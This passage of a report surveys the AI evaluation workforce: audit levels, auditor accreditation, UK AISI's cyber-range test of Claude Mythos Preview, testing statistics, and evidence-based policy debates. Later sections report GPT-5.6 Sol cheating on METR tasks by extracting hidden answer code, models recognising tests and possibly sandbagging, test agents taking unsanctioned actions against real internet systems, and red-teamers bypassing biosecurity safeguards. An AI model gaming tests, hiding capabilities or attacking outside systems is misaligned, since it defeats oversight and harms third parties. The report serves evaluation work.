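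| 3 | Several years | White-box access to all models, plus any system or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Everything, including unannounced inspections of buildings | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

At the lowest level, auditors largely believe what the company tells them. At the second, they repeat some of its tests and check whether staff followed the written rules. Only the highest level could satisfy someone who assumes the company will cheat whenever it can. The authors think such audits might one day be needed to check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

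They recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they considered the third level at least very difficult and the fourth infeasible. They counted METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the earliest audits at the first level. METR's autumn project at Anthropic was closer to the second level in length and access, but it focused on the pace of research and did not cover the company's safety practices as a whole.

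The authors' cost figures, which they call very uncertain, give a rough idea of how many people the work would take. If a year of one person's time costs $454,000, a first-level audit would take one person about 8 to 16 months. A $1 million audit would take one person a little over two years, so one such audit a year at each of seven companies would need about 15 full-time people. This fits the authors' view that the field could probably provide broad coverage at the lower levels if it drew on outside talent, but could not immediately meet demand for the highest levels.

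Total working time understates how hard it is to staff evaluations, because the specialists can't replace one another. A virologist with a free month can't help a team that needs someone to break into a server. The work also clusters around launch dates, so two companies that release models in the same week may both want the same expert.

### Accreditation and academics

Brundage and colleagues want a system of professional credentials to increase the supply of auditors. Candidates would first have to show basic knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics. They could then qualify in specialities such as capability testing, alignment, cybersecurity or biosecurity. Organisations could earn accreditation through their qualified staff and their systems for checking quality. People without credentials could still do technical analysis in a limited role and learn on the job.

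A developer could use such credentials to tell a capable newcomer from a firm that only claims AI expertise. But an exam could quickly go out of date, since a tester who knew last year's models may struggle with this year's agents. The authors therefore want an oversight body that can inspect auditors and take credentials away. They would base it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies.

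The paper calls training for academics a particularly promising use of the accreditation system. Graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors often have the technical skills already and might welcome the income and experience, but they may know little about conducting an audit. A doctoral student who can examine a model's internal workings, for example, may never have interviewed a security team or handled a company's secrets.

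Academics have conflicts of interest too. A student who hopes to join Anthropic next year may not want to write a damaging report about it. The authors would normally require a cooling-off period for people moving between auditors and AI companies, but a long one could leave too few experts. They suggest letting recent company employees do narrow technical jobs instead, under a lead auditor who owns no shares in the company.

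University schedules are another obstacle. An academic with lectures to give may be unable to set other work aside for a three-week test. Longer audits would suit universities better, but they also need the most access and the strictest security.

### Where the market fails

In most cases the developer chooses its evaluator, negotiates what the evaluator may examine and decides whether to invite it back, so companies can shop around for a lenient one. A narrow test can also produce an accurate but misleading result. For example, an evaluator might correctly find that a public chatbot is well protected while the company's staff use a stronger model with fewer restrictions.

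Outsiders often can't tell when this has happened. Brundage and colleagues note that Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside testing without naming the testers. When evaluators aren't named, the quality of their work has little effect on their reputation. METR, Transluce, SecureBio, AVERI and four other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. The forum is trying to improve this with a shared standard, under which evaluators are asked to disclose who they are, what they tested, how their access was limited and what they were not allowed to publish. It cannot force developers to agree to those terms.

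A careful company also spends money and staff time on outside evaluation, risks leaks and may have to delay a launch, while the public gets much of the added safety. A less careful competitor can make similar claims about its model without having it independently tested. In January, OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. There was no known independent testing of Chinese models before release.

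Evaluators may also be unwilling to take the most important jobs. If a company blamed a small non-profit's report for a fall in its share price, it could sue for far more than the non-profit's budget, so the non-profit might turn down the riskiest models. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. Independent researchers who test public models have a similar problem, because a developer can close their accounts for breaking its terms of use. Developers could solve this problem themselves by giving researchers written permission to test and promising not to retaliate over what they find.

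## What the work consists of and which skills it takes

An evaluation involves much the same steps whether a government, a contractor or a non-profit runs it. Testers choose a harm to test for, build a test for it, get the best performance they can from the model, check what it actually did and explain the result to people who may have no technical training. Hardly anyone can do all of this well, so testing teams combine several professions and include many people who have never trained a model.

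### One evaluation from start to finish

In April 2026 UK AISI tested whether Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced that month, could take over a simulated company network. It published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Such work starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how. Here the attacker has already got into a company's network and wants to control all of it. Writing a threat model takes knowledge of real attacks, which people usually gain by working in threat intelligence or the security services, or by investigating break-ins. UK AISI listed threat models among the responsibilities in its advertisement for a Cyber Security researcher and invited threat intelligence experts to apply.

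The designers then turn the threat into a task. UK AISI built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a practice network of several computers. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from a first look around the network to full control. Testers count the steps a model completes, so they can distinguish one that failed near the end from one that got nowhere. The designers have to plant weaknesses that a skilled attacker could find and close any shortcuts around the hard parts. Penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, and people who set puzzles for hacking competitions often have this skill.

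Testers need a human baseline to know how hard a task is. UK AISI estimates that people would take about 20 hours to finish The Last Ones. Its paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers a separate set of shorter cyber tasks, for which UK AISI timed experts on just over a third and used expert estimates for the rest. It has only a few timings for the six longest tasks, because few experts have days to spare. Testers also have to give every participant the same instructions and tools, and decide how to treat the results of those who give up. These are skills that psychologists and other experimental scientists learn and software engineers often don't.

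The next step is elicitation, for which engineers write a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, passes on its commands and returns the results. In an earlier project described in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, staff spent two weeks improving a scaffold for cyber tasks and raised a leading model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. They tuned the scaffold on a separate set of tasks from the ones used to test it. Their best scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unimproved one needed. Software engineers with experience of AI agents usually do this work, but they need advice from hackers about which tools and hints would help.

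The model also needs a contained environment. Infrastructure engineers set up the machines, block the connections the model shouldn't have, record every command and reset the network after each attempt. This is ordinary cloud and network engineering, except that the model is attacking the system from inside.

Models don't do the same thing every time, so a single attempt is weak evidence. UK AISI ran Mythos Preview on The Last Ones 10 times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. Engineers have to keep such long runs going and notice when a crash has invalidated one. Some older models had only five runs at the full limit, so comparisons with them are less reliable.

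After the runs, someone with domain knowledge reads the transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did, because a score alone can easily mislead. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching that equipment, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at industrial attacks.

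A statistician or data scientist then works out how far chance could explain the result, and someone writes it up for officials. The writer needs to know what the test measured and what the officials have to decide. Until it published the Trends Report, UK AISI shared its findings mainly inside government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, so these were its main readers for two years.

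### What three successes in ten attempts mean

Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of its 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic supplied later, finished in 6 of 10 attempts. That is twice the completion rate, but ten attempts are too few to be sure that the newer version is twice as good.

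A Wilson interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit such a count reasonably well. If *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded, *n* is the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 3 successes in 10, the middle of the interval is about 36% and the margin about 25 percentage points on each side.

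| Version of Mythos Preview | Finished | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Later | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |

The two ranges overlap between 31% and 60%. That doesn't rule out a real difference, but comparing the two versions directly doesn't settle the question either. Given a total of nine successes in 20 attempts, two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). If the true rates were 30% and 60%, testers would need around 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 100 million tokens per attempt, that could take more than 8 billion tokens.

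As further evidence of improvement, the later version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

An official could safely conclude that Mythos Preview can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone has given it access. One success is enough to show this, provided the testers have ruled out cheating. Attackers may also be able to try repeatedly. At a 30% success rate per attempt, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success, and at 11% the chance would be 44%. A model that failed all 10 attempts wouldn't be clearly safe, because its true success rate could still be as high as 28%.

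But the official couldn't conclude that the model would defeat a well-defended company, because the range had no active defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The Wilson interval doesn't cover this uncertainty. It accounts only for luck on one network, not for how the model would do on a different one.

For tests with many separate tasks, UK AISI calculates a success rate for each task, then divides the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of tasks to get the standard error. With 25 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error would be 8 percentage points. If the tasks differ a lot in difficulty, repeating each one more often hardly reduces this error. Adding tasks helps more, which is one reason people who can write good tasks are so useful.

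### Inspect, a shared tool for testers

UK AISI released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024 for anyone to use free of charge. Tests written with it have three main parts:

- The dataset contains the questions or tasks, with correct answers or instructions for marking.
- The solver tells the software what to do with the model, from sending a single prompt to running an agent with tools.
- The scorer marks the result, by comparing text, asking a model or using a rule the tester has written.

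One example in UK AISI's *Inspect* documentation uses short stories about people who move objects between rooms. In one story, a character moves some boots from the bathtub to the pantry, and the question is where the boots were at the beginning. The solver prompts the model to reason step by step, answer and then criticise its own answer. The scorer uses a model to compare the final answer with the correct one, "bathtub". To repeat the test on another company's model, the tester changes the model's name in the command and supplies an access key for that company's service.

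Inspect can also isolate code that a model writes, require approval before an agent uses a tool, record how a human does on a computing task as a baseline, and save logs for later reading. A separate open-source package, Inspect Cyber, adds a framework for hacking tests. The collection now includes more than 200 ready-made evaluations, according to UK AISI.

Shared software makes testing skills easier to take from one employer to another. Someone who learns to build tests in Inspect at a university can use the same methods at a government institute or a contractor, and a beginner can practise at home on public models. The institute's own engineers will also know how to repair a test that a contractor hands over. Shared tools also make results easier to compare. When UK AISI released the first collection of ready-made tests, it noted that organisations running evaluations often struggled because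 they lacked common standards of measurement.

The portability of Inspect skills has limits, though. The institute didn't require Inspect in any of the 2026 job advertisements discussed below, probably because a good Python programmer can learn it quickly. The software is also still changing, and UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), released in September, carries a "beta" label. Running 200 public tests also doesn't teach anyone to write a new one that models haven't seen.

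### What employers asked for in 2026

UK AISI's *Cybersecurity Engineer* advertisement allots 60% of the job to designing and developing evaluations, 30% to infrastructure, and 10% to research and communication. Applicants needed strong Python and experience in at least one area of offensive security, such as penetration testing, range design or bug hunting. They did not need to have done machine-learning research, and one suggested background was a penetration tester with as little as one year's experience.

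Other posts in 2026 called for different mixtures:

| UK AISI post | Main work | Skills required |
|---|---|---|
| Research engineer, societal impacts | Experiments with people and AI; model evaluations; data collection | Python; data engineering, machine-learning engineering or web development; ability to follow recent research papers |
| Technical programme manager, cyber | Turning broad questions into research plans; removing obstacles; working with government partners | Experience with technical teams; fluency in frontier AI, but no research background in it |
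| Technical programme manager, chemistry and biology | Similar work, including joint research with defence and health agencies | The same, plus comfort with classified limits |

The engineering post comes from UK AISI's *Research Engineer* advertisement, and the other two come from its advertisements for *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* and *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio*. The chemistry and biology manager might need Developed Vetting, which typically requires around 10 years of residence in the UK. In the same advertisement, the manager is responsible for keeping the research technically sound, while other colleagues communicate the results.

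These advertisements cover most steps of the workflow. In UK AISI's *Expression of Interest* notice for the cyber team, the daily work includes building ranges, testing models before release and checking cases in which models appear to have cheated. The exception is statistics, which none of these posts lists as a separate requirement, although the cybersecurity engineer has to design metrics and interpret results. UK AISI has a "Science of Evaluations" team, so specialists there may do the harder analysis.

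Statistical work is easier to find in the US centre's team descriptions. NIST says the applied systems team checks whether a benchmark measures what it should, whether it predicts anything useful and whether its statistics are sound. The frontier assessment team looks for ways to measure partial progress on hard tasks and to compare models' costs fairly. It also writes briefings and memos for officials. The agent security team attacks models by hand and with automated tools. The chemistry and biology team evaluates general-purpose models as well as models that predict or design biological molecules. None of these teams was hiring in the autumn, so the descriptions are better evidence of what the work involves than of how many jobs there are.

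### From question sets to practice networks

In 2023 UK AISI's cyber testers mostly questioned models in a chat window. They moved on to "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and then to ranges such as The Last Ones. They needed harder tests because models kept passing the existing ones. According to the Trends Report, success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in late 2023 to 50% in 2025. In April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier.

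The institute's shorter tasks soon became too easy to be informative. Its testers use them to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human expert time) at which the model succeeds at a chosen rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes. In February 2026 UK AISI estimated that this horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

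The institute can calculate a horizon only because that limit lowers the models' success rates, which are otherwise too high. UK AISI is building new ranges with active defences, which will need people who know how companies detect and stop intrusions as well as people who know how to break in.

Tests of chemistry and biology developed in a similar way. The institute wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions and gave them to people with PhDs, who scored 48% on chemistry and 38% on biology. Models overtook the biologists in 2024. Testers then asked models to write whole laboratory procedures and marked them out of 10, where a score below 5 meant that something essential was missing. For some procedures, they had people try the instructions in a laboratory to check whether the marks reflected how well the instructions worked. Later tests included photographs of problems a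 novice might run into.

Red-teaming got harder for at least some models. In two tests six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to get round the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to get round the second's. The expert could use a publicly known weakness against the first model but had to invent a new attack for the second. UK AISI has found a way through the safeguards of every system it has tested, so those safeguards differ mainly in how much skill and time an attacker needs to get round them.

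### A trial that needed laboratory staff

An experiment with novices takes very different skills from a hacking test. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience try five tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks represented parts of the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and nobody taught the participants the techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading language models, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI tools.

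The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 succeeded (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. People with models also got further through the intermediate steps. After seeing the data, the researchers pooled the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests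 a modest benefit but doesn't rule out no benefit.

The trial was too small given how few people succeeded in either group. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the actual rates, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A larger pilot might have revealed the problem, and recognizing the need for one takes skill in trial design rather than machine learning.

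Running the trial took a team that few AI companies or testing institutes would have available. An ethics board approved it, an independent statistician assigned people to groups, and two coordinators carried samples so that the people grading them didn't know which group they came from. Staff gave safety training and blocked AI tools on the control group's computers. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, which comes to roughly 22,000 hours across all participants. That is more than the 16,000 hours UK AISI expected from about 20 planned uplift studies.

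Good scores on text tasks can't replace this work. UK AISI found that non-experts with access to models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also reported from internal studies that novices who used a model more were more likely to succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The trial by Hong and colleagues found no such link for cell culture, and both of its groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. The studies covered different tasks and perhaps different models, so they don't directly contradict each other. But a novice with a chatbot will find it easier to write a good procedure than to carry it out. The trial's models were also more than a year old by late 2026, so its result isn't an upper limit on what newer ones could do.

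### Models that cheat or notice the test

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced three very different results from the same runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks to find the task length at which it succeeded half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

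| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

None of the three rules is obviously right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's skill, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model for something other than the skill METR wanted to measure. Discarding the attempt left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

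METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors partly from other test scores from OpenAI and the general trend. A tester who only ran the software and reported the first number would have missed these problems. To notice the cheating, a tester must understand the tasks well enough to recognise a suspiciously clever solution. Deciding how to count it also requires a judgement about what the test is for.

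The wording of a task can also affect how often models cheat. A vague instruction leaves it unclear what the rules forbid, so task writers need some of the skills used to draft exam regulations.

Some models also notice that they are being tested. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw written reasoning, in which METR saw the model reason about the test environment. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. It could also sandbag, or deliberately do badly, to hide what it can do. In the Trends Report, UK AISI confirmed that models can sandbag subtly when instructed to, but said it had not yet caught one doing so unprompted. It tried to detect sandbagging by reading models' answers and reasoning, and by using small programs that look for signs of it in a model's internal activity. Both methods were less accurate with a larger model on a more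 complicated task.

METR found the open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. METR might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. The argument is reasonable, but it means testers would need deeper access to a company's systems to tell whether a well-behaved model was honest or had become better at hiding misbehaviour.

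### Tests that reached real systems

More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise as tests and give better evidence about real attacks, but they can also do damage. In July 2026, agents in a UK AISI cyber test took action against real people and organisations on the live internet. UK AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

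UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safety filters, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The agents had not escaped from their test environment. The institute said in its technical report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), that the attempts had failed and that it knew of no real-world harm. Another independent tester disclosed incidents on the same day. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that, across the two organisations' disclosures, some attempts to compromise outside systems had succeeded.

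UK AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had lasted from 25 to 28 July, so someone monitoring the runs live might have stopped it sooner. Network engineers can limit an agent to a list of approved addresses or build a convincing imitation of the internet, though an imitation takes more work and a capable model may detect that it is fake. A test with a live connection also needs someone on duty who can shut it down and someone who can contact the people affected. These are ordinary jobs in cybersecurity operations, and such incidents give testing bodies a strong reason to hire for them.

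### Work that AI systems can take over

AI systems already do part of the testers' work. Models mark answers in UK AISI's chemistry and biology tests, and automated tools carry out some of the US centre's red-teaming. UK AISI also publishes an index of Inspect's documentation so that coding agents (AI systems that write software) can help build tests.

In one UK AISI experiment, a frontier model found a five-step attack that would have let an ordinary user of a shared computing system reach other people's data. UK AISI spent less than £150 on tokens for the model that found it, less than a day's pay for its most junior technical staff. Its engineers could follow the attack but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The whole project cost under £1,000 in tokens, not counting the time engineers spent choosing the system, setting up the work and checking the findings.

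The tasks that are easiest to automate are often beginners' work, such as writing routine questions, setting up an existing test for a new model or checking transcripts for obvious errors. Automating them could reduce the number of junior testers a team needs. But cheaper tests may lead institutes to run more of them, and each extra test can produce odd results that someone has to investigate. Human trials will still need people to train participants and handle samples.

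UK AISI still recruits junior staff. Besides the engineering post open to people with a year's experience, it invited cyber experts and software engineers at all levels to express interest in its cyber team. New testers will probably need to know more when they start, though, because someone has to notice when a coding agent has written a test that a model can pass without the intended skill. People have usually learned to spot such faults by writing tests and reading hundreds of transcripts themselves. An institute that automates all of that work may save money for a few years but then have nobody to replace its senior testers.

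## How the demand for measurable evidence favours research on language models

Almost every model that governments want to test is a language model, so officials who ask for evidence about current AI are in practice asking for experiments on language models. This demand could shape what safety researchers study in five ways. Contracts and job advertisements show what governments ask for, but we need other evidence to show that researchers changed their plans in response.

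| Channel | What would show it at work | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Officials need findings about models already on sale | Public money going to tests of current models | Direct |
| Results must be comparable and quick | Researchers or funders dropping slow projects for fast ones | Direct for the time limits, inference for the effect |
| Jobs reward experience with current models | Researchers changing topic to qualify | Direct for the requirements, inference for the effect |
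| Grants and shared tools make the next similar study cheaper | Grants paying for studies that would not otherwise have happened; later studies reusing the tools | Partly direct |
| Scores earn more attention than proofs or concepts | More citations and press coverage for scores than for theory of similar quality | Inference |

### From officials' questions to research topics

UK AISI's mission is to give governments an "empirical understanding" of the safety of advanced AI, according to Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*. Most of the money in its ten largest known contracts went on tests, help with buying tests, or participants for experiments, which fits that mission. A theorist whose results don't apply to any particular model has little to offer under such contracts.

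Time limits also suit experiments. The European code treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, but nobody can promise a proof in that time. AISI's Challenge Fund gives researchers longer, but it pays them monthly in arrears and ties payment to milestones, according to AISI's *Grants* page. An experiment divides easily into milestones, such as writing the tasks, running the models and analysing the results, whereas a mathematician may work for eleven months without a result and then solve the problem in the twelfth. Theorists can still apply by offering partial results as milestones, but these terms probably make applying less attractive.

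Officials also want to compare this year's model with last year's. Testers can rerun the same hacking tasks on each new model. To compare models on a concept such as "deception", someone first has to turn it into a task that can be scored, and that task can leave out much of the original concept.

The job advertisements of 2026 asked for people who could build evaluations, attack models or run experiments with them. A doctoral student can see that a thesis on red-teaming would help more with those applications than one on idealised agents. Finding out how many students chose their topics for that reason would require surveys or career histories.

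The evidence is slightly better for grants. The Challenge Fund asked for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". If the applicants were candid, the grants caused new work, though every applicant had a reason to say that their research depended on the money. The fund was meant to help develop new "AI tools, evaluations, and mitigations", and AISI told applicants that it might use their findings in tests of real models. But not all of AISI's grants favour such work. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each for research on protecting infrastructure and other systems that society relies on.

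One funded study can also reduce the work needed for the next. The British government is funding five full-time researchers at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, to spend two years studying models that notice when someone is testing them. The team plans to release its benchmarks and software, along with recipes for training "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it. A later team could start from these instead of building its own. Inspect, AISI's free testing software, also saves researchers from building their own tools. Theorists build on each other's proofs too, but a newcomer needs longer to get a first result from a proof than from ready-made software.

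Industry also funds work with this emphasis. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reported in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* that it gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees through its AI Safety Fund. The funding calls covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents.

The argument that measurable work attracts more attention rests mostly on how AI research works in general. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes benchmarks as the main scaffolding behind progress in the field. Scores let people rank models, and each new model brings another ranking and another news story. METR owes much of its fame to a chart, but it also did careful work on an important question, so its success doesn't show that a score attracts more attention than an equally good concept.

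### The case for evidence-based AI policy

People who call for "evidence-based AI policy" generally want strong evidence of a risk before governments adopt costly or far-reaching rules. Casper and colleagues quote politicians, academics and an investor who make this call, and warn against treating them as a single group.

The most developed version of the demand for measurable evidence comes from a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by 17 academics led by Rishi Bommasani. They argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers pursue "highly committal" policies. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. He thinks the discussion so far rests mostly on "research questions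 and hypotheticals". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that nobody can give a meaningful probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, because there are no past cases to calibrate it against.

The demand for evidence has affected legislation. When Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had told him there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

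The argument is strongest for rules that would be expensive or hard to reverse. If a government bans a kind of model because it might help novices make viruses, and it turns out not to help them, the public loses the model's benefits and is no safer.

People who want to wait for evidence before restricting AI further still want someone to collect it. Bommasani and colleagues proposed milestones that include research on the marginal risk of AI for each kind of harm, which uplift studies are meant to measure. They also called for evaluation and red-teaming. Opponents and supporters of a new restriction on AI can therefore both want the government to hire more testers.

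### What the evidence leaves out

Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence. They object to requiring a high standard of evidence when the available evidence leaves out certain harms, because policymakers will then neglect those harms.

Some harms are easy to measure. For example, a tester can quickly check whether a model trained not to say hateful things about a group says them anyway. The same model may still associate different groups with different words and ideas, which is harder to detect. Even a good score can mislead. Casper and colleagues cite a study by Ren and colleagues, who found that many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capability.

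Harms with no precedent leave even less evidence. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth, in 1986. Casper and colleagues say the earlier successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. A model could likewise pass years of tests and then cause a disaster under conditions nobody had tried.

The paper also discusses who produces the evidence. Birhane and colleagues examined 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 and found that values connected with performance appeared far more often than user rights and ethical principles. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Companies also decide what outsiders learn about failures. After Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never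 published a report on what had gone wrong.

Birhane's sample ends almost four years before Britain set up the first public testing body, so governments' demand for test results can't explain the preference for performance that she found. At most, that demand could have strengthened the preference later.

Casper and colleagues are harsher about motives, comparing calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' efforts to delay regulation. They report that five of the 17 people who wrote *A Path* had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. Their journal-style disclosure standard is reasonable, but an undisclosed interest doesn't make an argument wrong. The tobacco comparison is also imperfect, because by 1965 researchers had studied large numbers of smokers who had fallen ill, whereas nobody has comparable data on catastrophes caused by AI.

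### Policies that seek evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while required nutrition labels are process regulation. They accept that uncertainty can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to introduce labels sooner, because labels produce information.

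They propose 15 such policies. Three would directly create work for testers: government institutes that evaluate models, compulsory risk assessments by developers, and compulsory assessments by independent third parties. Others would require developers to register their most advanced systems, report serious incidents and document their security measures. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they compared fully required third-party assessments. China, the EU and South Korea partly required them, while Brazil, Canada, the UK and the US did not require them at all.

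Casper and colleagues answer the objection that the policies would burden developers by replying that the largest companies had already promised to do much of this. That answer is right about registration, which costs little, but Brundage and colleagues put the cheapest form of independent audit at $300,000 or more. Others worry that the information would lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply convincingly that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is what evidence-based policy is supposed to mean.

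The proposal raises the concern that policymakers neglect unprecedented harms, but an assessor needs a system to assess. The proposed rules would pay for much more research on existing models. Registration would extend this research to models that companies use only internally, and incident reports and whistleblowers could reveal problems that the tests weren't designed to find. But these measures would reveal little about a system that developers may build in ten years' time.

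### Social harms and the role of demand

Bias, privacy and pollution are harms that people can study now, but developers don't report on them consistently. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models and 248 sources published after release, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They also interviewed developers.

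The study covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Developers' own reporting was sparse, often superficial, and declining for bias and environmental impact. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. But they can't report on everything, because only the developer can authoritatively say where its training data came from or what infrastructure it used.

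Difficulty of measurement can't be the whole explanation, because metering a training run's electricity is far easier than finding out whether a novice could use the model to make a virus. The interviews suggest another reason is that developers gave these disclosures low priority unless customers or compliance required them. This supports the idea that demand helps determine what evidence developers report, but it doesn't show whether demand also determines what independent researchers study.

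Reuel and colleagues left out joint evaluations with organisations such as UK AISI and METR because these evaluations dealt with risks outside the study, such as biosecurity. They also left out effects on trust, inequality and jobs, which depend on how people use a model. Those effects may be among the most important, but testing a model before release can reveal little about them.

### Failures that tests miss

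Some failures are too rare for ordinary testing to find. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one in every 100,000 conversations. A tester who tries 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A service with 10 million conversations a day would produce about 100 cases daily.

If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is:

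1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large

A thousand tests without a failure leave open a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real users' conversations. That resemblance is especially hard to achieve when an attacker is searching for a weakness. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, has a grant to adapt statistical tools for rare events to language models.

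More tests won't help if the model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. The ELLIS team hopes to measure this awareness and reduce it. If it succeeds, other people's evaluations will be more trustworthy, but the work will still consist of experiments on current models.

### The Alignment Project as a counterexample

The demand for measurement does not seem to push public money only towards experiments on language models, since UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, a fund that has supported mathematicians and economists.

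The institute launched the fund in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. That was a large sum for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* calculated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, nearly twice the combined value of AISI's ten largest known testing contracts. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of that, so the fund doesn't reflect government priorities alone.

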